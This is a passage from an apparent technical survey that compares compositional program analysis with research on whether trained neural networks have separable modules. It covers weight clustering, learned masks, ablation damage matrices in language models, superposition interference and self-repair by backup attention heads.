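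| Emacs 22.1 | 399,000 | 1,554 | 285 | 10.5 hours |
| Gimp 2.6 | 959,000 | 2 | 4 | 1.1 hours |
| Ghostscript 9.00 | 1,363,000 | 39 | 10 | 4.1 hours |

Ghostscript, which processes documents for printing, has over three times as many lines as Emacs but took less than half as long to analyse. The analysis tracks 201,161 locations in Ghostscript, which are variables and other pieces of memory. An average block, a run of statements with no branches, changes about 10 of them. Oh and colleagues conclude that the time depends more on this sparsity than on the size of the program. Finding the dependences took most of the time. For Ghostscript it took nearly four hours, while solving the equations took under 12 minutes.

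Tracking relations between variables makes the dependences much less sparse. The researchers also tried an octagon analysis, which records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, such as x − y ≤ 3. They kept related variables in small groups, averaging 5 to 7 variables, but a change to one variable affects every group that contains it. In the mail server Sendmail, a block changed an average of 21 locations in the interval analysis and 468 groups in the octagon analysis. The interval analysis took 12 minutes, while the octagon analysis took 18 hours and used 29 gigabytes of memory. Sendmail, at 130,000 lines, was the largest program the octagon analysis finished.

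Even this whole-program method relies partly on procedure boundaries. Tracing dependences straight through a shared procedure creates false routes from one caller to another, like those that Sharir and Pnueli excluded. In real C programs, where every procedure can access thousands of variables, these false routes nearly stopped the analysis from scaling. The researchers fixed this by finding the dependences within one procedure at a time. They treated each call as a single step that uses and defines whatever the called procedure uses and defines, in effect a very coarse procedure summary. They also assumed that unknown outside procedures have no side effects, so the tool would miss any effect `callback` has on `hits`.

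Restricting the kinds of programs analysed can also help. Oh and colleagues mention Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical software that scales to hundreds of thousands of lines. It is designed for programs without recursion or backward jumps, so those programs can't contain call cycles like Vim's. This lets Astrée step through a program much as a computer would run it, which is very efficient.

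### What separate analysis loses in precision

The specification for device removal in the Firewire driver was too narrow because Abductor analyzed the procedure without its callers. The *Intermediate report for WP6* from ADVENT, a European project on verifying systems software, includes an experiment by Castelnuovo, Naik and colleagues that measures this kind of loss. Their analysis puts two variables in the same group if a chain of pointers, followed in either direction, may connect the objects they refer to. Compilers can use the groups to decide which pieces of code can safely run in parallel, so smaller groups are better.

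A top-down version analysed each procedure once for every different grouping that reached it from a caller, while a bottom-up version summarised each procedure just once. In tests on five Java programs, the top-down version's groups were 2% to 5% smaller on average for the three smaller programs. On the two largest, the top-down version hadn't finished after six hours, while the bottom-up version took less than an hour on each.

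The loss came from statements like `x.f := y`, which make a field of x's object point to y's object and so join their groups. If x or y is always null at that point, there is nothing to join, and the top-down version could keep the groups separate, but the bottom-up version always joined them.

The researchers had chosen an analysis that suits summaries. If d is the grouping before a statement, the statement's effect has the form

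$$f(d) = (d \sqcap a) \sqcup b$$

where ⊓ splits groups, ⊔ merges them, and a and b depend only on the statement. For example, `x := y` takes x out of its group and puts it in y's group, whatever the groups are. The researchers proved that a bottom-up analysis of this form loses nothing compared with a top-down one, provided that splitting and merging also interact in a certain way. The 2% to 5% was the price of simplifying the original analysis to fit. The usual kind of pointer analysis doesn't fit, because `x := y` gives x whatever targets y has at that moment. Other analyses may therefore lose more. The researchers also didn't measure whether the loss would matter to a compiler.

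### Sparse dependence without modules

All the analyses that handled a million lines of code work with few facts at each step and discard most of the program's state. Modular design helps, because a procedure with a narrow interface can affect only a few things. But even a system without modules can have sparse dependence, where each part depends on few others.

Suppose each of 1,000 parts depends on three others chosen at random. Only 3,000 of the 999,000 possible dependences exist, so a sparse analysis has little information to propagate. But any division into two equal halves is likely to cut hundreds of dependences, so neither half has a narrow interface. A system can also be modular without being sparse. If 1,000 parts form two groups of 500, with every part depending on all the others in its group and a single link between the groups, the system has two clear modules but about 499,000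 dependences.

A neural network might therefore be practical to analyse even without modules, if each of its steps depended on only a few facts. Oh and colleagues' tool could estimate what each statement used and changed from a quick pass over the program, because each statement names its variables. But every part of a transformer can read the whole residual stream, so an estimate of what each part uses, based on the wiring alone, would include everything. To benefit from sparse analysis, researchers would first have to find a description of the network in which most of these dependences are absent or too weak to matter.

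## Do trained networks contain separable modules? Clustering, masking and ablation tests

A transformer's wiring doesn't show whether it has modules, so researchers examine the trained weights and test the effects of changing them. They ask whether the weights form clusters, with strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones between clusters, whether a subset of the weights can perform some function without the rest, and whether removing that subset harms only that function.

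These tests can give different answers for the same network. Suppose a network contains two complete copies of the weights that add numbers. Either copy is enough for addition, so removing one does no harm. Or suppose addition and translation use separate clusters of neurons, but both depend on a few shared neurons that read the input. Removing the shared neurons ruins both functions, however clearly the clusters are separated. To examine one part separately, an analyst needs to know its interface, and clusters are only indirect evidence about that.

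### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the size of the weight between them, ignoring its sign. An algorithm then divides the neurons into k groups, X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>k</sub>. The normalised cut measures how much connection strength the division cuts through:

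$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W is the total strength of the connections between a group and the rest of the network. The volume, vol, is the sum of the connection strengths at each neuron in the group, so connections inside the group count twice. Dividing the normalised cut by k gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a group's boundary.

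For example, suppose neurons a and c both feed neurons b and d. The connections a–b and c–d have strength 4, and a–d and c–b have strength 1. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, each group has a volume of 10, and the connections between them have a total strength of 2. The normalised cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4, and a fifth of the total connection strength runs between the groups.

Uneven weights form some clusters by chance, so the researchers also measured copies of each network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer. In the example, a shuffle might give both connections of strength 4 to neuron a, and the best division into two groups would then have a normalised cut of about 1.1. If a trained network has a lower normalised cut than all its shuffled copies, its clusters probably come from the arrangement of the weights and not just from their sizes.

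An earlier version of this research, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used small networks that classify images. The researchers pruned each network to 10% of its weights, divided it into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

| Training images | More clustered than every shuffled copy | The same, with dropout |
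|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 networks | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Five of the CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clustered than all their shuffled copies. Even where networks were more clustered than their shuffled copies, the difference was often small. The normalised cut of the MNIST networks without dropout averaged 2.00, against 2.04 for the shuffled copies, so about half of the connection strength crossed group boundaries in both. The paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

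The 2021 paper covers more kinds of network, and its results also vary. In the main tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, simple networks in which every neuron connects to the whole next layer were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies whenever training didn't penalise large weights. On some other tasks, such networks often weren't. After pruning, small convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were never more clustered than all their shuffled copies. A larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout or pruning was much less clustered than its shuffled copies, with an average normalised cut of 8.2 for 12 groups, against 3.8 for the copies. With dropout and pruning, it was more clustered than its copies, at 6.3 against 8.0.

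Filan and colleagues also examined six well-known photograph classifiers that other researchers had trained. All six were more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. In ResNet-50, about 34.4% of the connection strength crossed group boundaries, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled copies. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to be much help to anyone trying to examine one group separately.

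Clusters seem to come from learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels couldn't learn the labels and ended up no more clustered than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images, the networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clustered than every shuffled copy.

Tasks that divide naturally also led to stronger clustering. In one test, each picture showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. These networks clustered more than their shuffled versions, and by a wider margin than networks trained on pairs of matching digits. This would be expected if some neurons process the left digit and others the right, but the normalised cut depends only on the weights, so it can't confirm what any cluster does.

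### When the analyst chooses the number of modules

Clustering algorithms usually require the number of groups as an input, and that choice can change the result. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned networks into 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all of them beat their shuffled copies, but none of the 40 networks did when divided into two.

The same issue arises in a more recent method for language models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons by activity instead of by connections. They run a model on many text samples and record how active each neuron is on each sample, after rescaling so that neurons are comparable. The analyst chooses a number of modules, K. The algorithm then puts every neuron and every sample into exactly one module, trying to maximise

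$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

where ξ is the average activity of neurons on samples in their own module, and U<sub>k</sub> and S<sub>k</sub> are the neurons and samples in module k. B keeps the modules similar in size, because a single tiny module makes it small. Starting from a rough grouping, the algorithm moves each neuron to the module that raises the score most, does the same for each sample, and repeats until nothing moves.

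The researchers applied this to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using K = 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. The modules had recognisable themes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one module for algorithmic programming at K = 10 became several at K = 20, including one for analysing and debugging code. Each module's average activity also helped predict a sample's category. In the largest model, a simple classifier using these averages was right 60% of the time with 5 modules and 82% with 15, but an ordinary clustering method reached 79% with 15.

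Neurons were most active on the samples in their own module, but the algorithm had chosen the modules to produce that pattern. It would also return ten modules for any network if set to find ten. A comparison with shuffled activity, like the one with shuffled weights, would show how much of the pattern comes from the search. Neither the activity pattern nor the classifier involves removing a module, so these results don't show whether the model could work without one.

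### Finding a subset that is enough

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, test functions directly. They argue that grouping neurons can mislead, because two functions may pass through the same neurons while using different weights. Their method therefore looks for individual weights. It takes a trained network, freezes its weights and learns a mask that keeps or removes each one:

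$$w_i' = w_i\, b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

During the search, b<sub>i</sub> is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−l<sub>i</sub></sup>), where l<sub>i</sub> is a number that gradient descent adjusts. At the start, every weight has a 90% chance of staying. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

where L<sub>task</sub> is the error on one chosen function, such as addition, and α sets the strength of the pressure to remove weights. The second term pushes every l<sub>i</sub> down, so a weight tends to survive only if the function needs it. At the end, the method keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

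If the masked network still performs the chosen function, the surviving weights are enough for it. The researchers then invert the mask, removing those weights and keeping the others. If the network loses only the chosen function, the removed weights were needed for that function and not for its other functions.

In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input selected the operation. The masks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between, so the network had partly specialised. With only the addition weights left, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input selected multiplication. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests its two operations were less separable.

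Another experiment tested whether networks reuse modules. The networks received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A programmer would write one addition procedure and call it twice. The trained networks learned two adders that shared few weights. After the researchers removed every weight in the mask for the first sum, the feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, but got the first right only 20% of the time. The LSTM got the second sum right 100% of the time and the first 2%.

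Without a shared procedure to summarise, someone who understood the first adder would still have to examine the second. The researchers found that sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were similar. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both do the calculation and route data to it.

A learned mask may not show how the full network works, because the search looks for any subset of weights that gives the right answers, and in a large network that subset might compute them differently. Removing weights from the full network avoids this problem but has others.

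### Removing neurons and testing everything else

A damage matrix records the results of many removals. Each row is a set of neurons to remove, and each column is a task to test afterwards. If A<sub>j</sub> is the accuracy on task j, the entry in row i and column j is

$$D_{ij} = A_j - A_j^{(-i)}$$

where the second term is the accuracy on task j after removing the neurons selected for task i. If every task had its own module, the entries on the diagonal would be large and all the others zero.

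*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the larger of two such studies from August 2026. It uses 46 tasks in four domains: 8 in language (such as making verbs agree with subjects), 20 in formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. The domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, though many of the tasks have not been tested in brain scanners. The six models, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

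Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. One prompt might be that Ali has just won a competition and the other that he has just lost it, with the model asked how Ali feels. For each neuron, the researchers computed

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \cdot \nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The bracket is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts. The last term, a gradient, measures how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model towards the right answer. A neuron therefore scores near zero if it responds to winning and losing in the same way or has no influence on the answer. The product only estimates the effect of changing the neuron, but it lets researchers score every neuron at once.

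For each task, Han and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

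Tasks in the same domain, with an overlap of 12.9%, share about 457 of their top 2,000 neurons, so even these tasks mostly use different top neurons. Tasks in different domains, with an overlap of 3.0%, share about 117. That is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 2,000 from a model with two million neurons would share about two.

The researchers then tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. For each pair, they ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of the neurons selected for the other task with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

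| Domain of the replaced neurons | Average drop on other tasks in the domain | Average drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain, and the evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Removing neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as removing the social neurons did, and the difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant.

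Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so the neuron overlap might reflect vocabulary. The researchers therefore grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four different measures. The best of these scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an early model that fails the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. But GPT-2 is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the main models, so that comparison can't separate the effects of ability and size.

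### How much depends on the cutoff and the replacement

Han and colleagues chose the 0.1% cutoff, and the separation weakens as the sets grow. Their supplement gives results for other cutoffs. The overlaps are averages over six models, while the accuracy drops come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Drop within a domain | Drop across domains |
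|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, so some of the increase in overlap is unavoidable. The accuracy drops are more informative. Replacing the top 0.1% of neurons lowers accuracy within the domain by 18.3 points, while replacing the top 5% lowers it by 43.0, so many of the neurons outside the smaller set also contribute to the domain. But the drop in other domains also rises, from 2.0 to 16.6 points, so the larger set is less separate.

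The result also depends on how the activations are replaced. The alternative activations come from a prompt with a different answer, so they push the model towards a mistake. The researchers also set each neuron to its average activation, which removes its information without pointing to a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning then shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The drops across domains were smaller, at 0.6 points for neurons from either domain, so the contrast remained.

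The selected neurons can strongly influence answers throughout their domain, but these smaller drops mean that the model solves most of the domain's other tasks without information from these neurons. Understanding only those neurons would therefore not explain how the model does arithmetic or predicts whether an object floats.

### Decodable without being separable

The other study from August 2026, *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), looked for modules for academic subjects and found none. It used three smaller models, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), which together have 939,008 neurons.

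The researchers measured each neuron's average activation M on text from four domains and computed the share that came from each:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

The researchers first used questions from four domains: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They called a neuron selective if one domain accounted for more than 60% of its activity. A neuron equally active in all four domains would have a share of 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons was selective, and in every model at least 99% of neurons had a largest share below 39%.

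Yet a simple classifier identified a question's subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible. Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 5 on physics questions and 4 on biology questions, and another has the reverse. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1 for physics and −1 for biology, which identifies the subject. But both neurons are active on both subjects, and neither has a share above 56%. If the model uses both neurons for both subjects, nobody can remove the physics part without damaging the biology part.

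If a classifier can read a property from a network's activations, the activations contain information about that property. The network may still have no separate part for it, and may not use the information the way the classifier does.

To test what the neurons do, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the activations of the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each subject, and compared the effect with that of zeroing an equally large random set. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy fell by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 on the subject whose neurons were zeroed and by 0.031 to 0.076 on the others. The paper calls this matrix of results flat, which is an overstatement, because accuracy fell up to 2.4 times as much on the subject whose neurons were zeroed as on the others. Part of the drop on other subjects came from zeroing the elementary science neurons, which lowered accuracy on every subject.

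### Languages and code

The same method gave very different results for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons were selective. The researchers again removed 2% of neurons for each domain, but now measured how well the model predicted text:

$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = \text{NLL}_d(S_{d'}) - \text{NLL}_d(S_{\text{rand}})$$

NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so higher values mean worse predictions. S<sub>d'</sub> is the set of neurons selected for domain d', and S<sub>rand</sub> is the random set. The average damage in the three models, from smallest to largest, was 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 on the diagonal and −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 off it. An increase of 3.37 means the typical probability of the correct token was about one twenty-ninth of what it was when the random set was removed. Removing the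 Chinese neurons from Mistral raised the measure by 8.58 for Chinese but only 0.013 for English.

The sets also shared at most 0.29% of their neurons. The low overlap is weaker evidence than the damage, because a neuron with a high share for one domain has little share left for another. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 1%, and the sets for academic subjects overlapped by at most 1.62%, even though those subjects had no selective neurons.

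Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on one may leave many of the weights used for the other unchanged. Biology and physics questions have similar sentences and much of the same vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training models on deliberately mixed or separated data.

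Removing the code neurons also damaged mathematics. The researchers gave each model 150 school mathematics problems, written in English.

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% correct | 37.3% correct | 40.7% correct |
| Random set | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
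| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code neurons left scores 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points lower than removing the random set did. But removing the random set also changed scores by 5.3 to 8.0 points, raising them in one model and lowering them in two. Each model had only one random set, so the table doesn't show how much removing a different one would have changed them. With 150 problems, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

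The choice of baseline also matters for Qwen2.5, where the random removal happened to raise the score. Removing the code neurons lowered the score by 12.0 points compared with the intact model, but by 17.3 points compared with the raised baseline. The baseline therefore makes the effect of the code neurons look larger, although the paper calls the effects in this model conservative because of it. In the other two models, the loss compared with the intact model was larger, at 32.0 and 22.7 points. The effect of the code neurons is probably real in all three models, but its size is uncertain.

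In Llama, compared with removing the random set, removing the English neurons also lowered the score by 13.3 points, and removing the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0. The researchers presume that Llama's training data contained more mathematics in Chinese.

The mathematics test also shows that a damage matrix can reveal effects only on the tasks it includes. In the matrix for the three languages and code, the code neurons seemed to affect almost nothing except code. Their effect on mathematics appeared only when the researchers added a test for it, so an analyst who relied on the original matrix would have defined the code neurons' interface too narrowly.

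### Why the two studies differ

Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning in English, while Armstrong and colleagues found no selective neurons for different subjects in English. One reason may be that different subjects can require the same operations. Questions about medicine and history can both require a model to recall a fact and match it to an answer, whereas adding two numbers and guessing how somebody feels are different operations. The studies agree where their domains are most alike. Arithmetic and code belong to the same domain in the larger study, and the code neurons in the smaller one also supported mathematics.

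The studies also select neurons differently. The smaller one selects neurons that are much more active in one domain, and the larger one selects neurons that influence the answer. A neuron that is equally active on arithmetic and social questions but affects only the arithmetic answers would show no selectivity by the first measure, but could have a high attribution score on arithmetic tasks by the second. Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons also produces a set for every task, even if those neurons are not specific to it, while a 60% threshold can leave a domain with none.

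Some of the disagreement comes from the share of neurons removed. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2%, 20 times the share in the headline result of the larger study. When Han and colleagues replaced 5%, the damage within a domain was 2.6 times the damage across domains, close to the maximum ratio of 2.4 for academic subjects. These two ratios come from different tasks and kinds of removal, but they are much closer than the headline results.

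Model size may also matter, since the smallest model in one study has more than three times as many parameters as the largest in the other. Larger models might develop more specialised neurons, or they might just solve the reasoning tasks well enough for researchers to find the neurons involved. Running both selection methods on the same models and domains would help separate these explanations.

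### Attention and small cross-effects

Both studies select and remove only neurons, leaving the attention heads intact. To subtract 129 from 132, a model has to bring information about both numbers to the position where it writes the answer, and only attention can move information between positions. If the same heads also move information for social and physical reasoning, the domains share a component that these experiments never removed.

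The studies also remove small sets of neurons from an otherwise intact model, whereas the learned masks keep a small set and remove everything else. The studies therefore don't show that the selected neurons are enough to perform any task on their own, and the other neurons might do most of the computation in every domain. A separable part also need not be a set of neurons, since a network may represent features as overlapping directions across many neurons (superposition).

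Small effects between domains also matter for compositional analysis. The frame rule guarantees that an analyst can ignore the rest of memory, but an average loss of 2.5 points gives no such guarantee. That average could come from small losses on every task or large losses on a few. Losses can also become substantial when a set is larger, as in Qwen2.5-32B, where they grew from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

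Even an entry of exactly zero would not establish independence. Cousot and Cousot define one part as dependent on another if any change in the second can affect the first. An ablation makes only one change, such as setting activations to zero, on one set of test prompts. A different change to the same neurons, or a prompt outside the set, could still reveal a dependence.

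## Superposition and shared state: why a network's parts interfere

The attention heads and neurons in a transformer's different layers affect one another only through the residual stream. The stream works like shared memory, as did the variable d in the earlier example, which `setup` changed and `share` read. A programmer can find every line that names d by searching the text, but a transformer allows no equivalent search, because each neuron reads a weighted sum of all the numbers in the stream. There might be 4,096 of them, and hardly any of the weights are exactly zero.

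In one respect, the stream is easier to handle than a global variable. Assigning to a variable erases its old value, but a layer can only add to the stream, so the final vector is an exact sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n$$

Here x<sub>0</sub> is the token's starting vector and c<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of layer i. An analyst can therefore trace every part of the final vector to a layer. But each contribution depends on the sum of all the earlier ones, so the analyst can't predict c<sub>i</sub> from layer i alone.

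A layer can also cancel earlier material by adding its opposite. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, which means the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote if both contributions are equally long. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. The pattern comes from training, since OLMo 7B lacked it after 5% of its training and had begun to show it by 21%.

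A summary of what one layer writes would therefore include material that the next layer removes. Analysing neighbouring layers together would avoid much of this problem, because the contributions of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. Layers with perpendicular contributions may still depend on each other, though, since a later layer may read what an earlier one wrote and write something different as a result.

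### More features than dimensions

If every feature's direction in the stream were perpendicular to all the others, a part could read one feature without picking up any other. But 4,096 dimensions allow only 4,096 perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that must use some directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with small networks that compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The simplest case has two features, each either 0 or 1, and one number in which to store them:

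$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

To recover f<sub>1</sub>, the network keeps h if it is positive and otherwise returns 0. To recover f<sub>2</sub>, it does the same with −h. This works unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature would get the second wrong on one input in 100.

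Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active. In the toy models, training gave some features their own dimension, made others share dimensions, and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and important they were. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of these findings would carry over to real networks.

### The noise from a hundred unrelated features

Suppose a part of a network measures feature i by projecting the stream onto that feature's direction, w<sub>i</sub>, which has length 1. The result is

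$$r_i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum is interference from all the other active features. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each product w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub> averages 0 and is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. One unrelated feature of strength 1 therefore shifts the reading by about 0.016, which seems negligible.

However, many features may be active at once. If their errors are independent, some cancel, and the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of active features. For 100 active features, it is √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. Suppose the part treats any reading above 0.5 as "present". An inactive feature crosses that threshold when its error exceeds 3.2 times the typical size, which has a probability of about 0.0007. With 100,000 features, about 70 inactive ones would seem to be present, alongside the 100 active ones.

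| Active features | Typical noise | Expected false readings among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | about 0.00001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 70 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1,200 |

Doubling the active features from 50 to 100 makes nearly harmless interference serious. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the 70 false readings to about 0.4, but the network would then miss about three of the 100 active features, because readings of active features are just as noisy.

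The frame rule makes the much stronger guarantee that memory outside a procedure's footprint doesn't change. In superposition, each unrelated feature has a small effect, and whether the analyst can ignore the total depends on how many features are active throughout the stream. So a contract for one part would need a precondition about all the others.

The calculation assumes random directions, equally strong features and independent errors. Training might produce better directions than random ones, and real features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that networks that compressed word lists from internet text arranged related words so that the overlaps between them helped to reconstruct the words. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that interference among features extracted from a small language model depended on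 both the angles between the features and how they occurred together.

Dependent errors can also make things worse. If all 100 overlaps were +1/64, they would add 1.56 to the reading, which is more than a feature's own signal. Protecting against every such combination takes many more dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as k<sup>2</sup> to work for every set of k active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that a width proportional to k log m, where m is the total number of features, is enough to read a given input with high probability. For 100 active features out of 100,000, k<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 and k log m is about 1,150, though both formulas leave out constant factors.

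Interference may be negligible on ordinary inputs but severe on unusual ones. Low interference on ordinary inputs would be enough for someone who wants to understand typical behaviour, but a sound analysis has to cover the unusual inputs too.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network has to store features and also compute new ones from them, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". A set of 1,000 yes-or-no features contains 499,500 pairs that could be combined this way, and a programmer might use one logic gate for each.

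In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that can detect whether both features in any given pair are active, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds only if at least two of its features are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are active. Other active features sometimes set off the same neurons, but the averaging keeps that error small if few features are active at once. When the d input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √d, for a fixed error and a fixed limit on active features.

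The errors can build up across layers. Suppose a network computes "a and b" by adding the two readings, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero. If a is 1, b is 0 and each reading is 0.16 too high, the result is 1.16 + 0.16 − 1 = 0.32, when it should be 0. If the next layer's inputs should also be 1 and 0 but are each 0.32 too high, the same calculation gives 0.64, and a threshold of 0.5 would classify a false statement as true.

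Hänni and colleagues remedy this by following each computing layer with a correction layer that pushes the values back towards 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues report that a network of width m could then imitate a logic circuit about m<sup>3/2</sup> wide on all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs, although this doubles the depth. The proof of this result is only a sketch.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, gave a design that applies a threshold after every stage, which makes it exact when at most two inputs are active. It needs √n neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, to compute any chosen list of n pairs. They also proved that a design of fixed depth and precision can't use many fewer neurons if it must be able to handle every such list. Storing n features takes only about log n dimensions if few are active at once, so a layer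 can hold far more features than it can compute.

In both designs, each neuron serves many pairs and each pair uses many neurons, so removing one neuron slightly damages many functions. Rounding would still help an analyst, because as long as the noise stays below the threshold, the next layer receives exactly 0 or 1 and the analyst can ignore the unrelated features, much as the frame rule allows.

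It is less certain whether training produces anything like this. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 neurons to apply the same simple function to each of 100 features. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When trained with an error measure that gives more weight to large errors, it shared neurons among features, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. The network had only one layer and no rounding step.

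### Parts that compensate for one another

Ablations can be misleading when later parts of the network respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from language models and found that another layer often compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

The best-studied case is a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to predicting "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

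An analyst who tested only the first three heads would conclude that they hardly matter. Testing every head individually doesn't solve the problem, because a backup may do nothing until the main heads are removed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the general point that scores for single components can't separate the interactions within a set.

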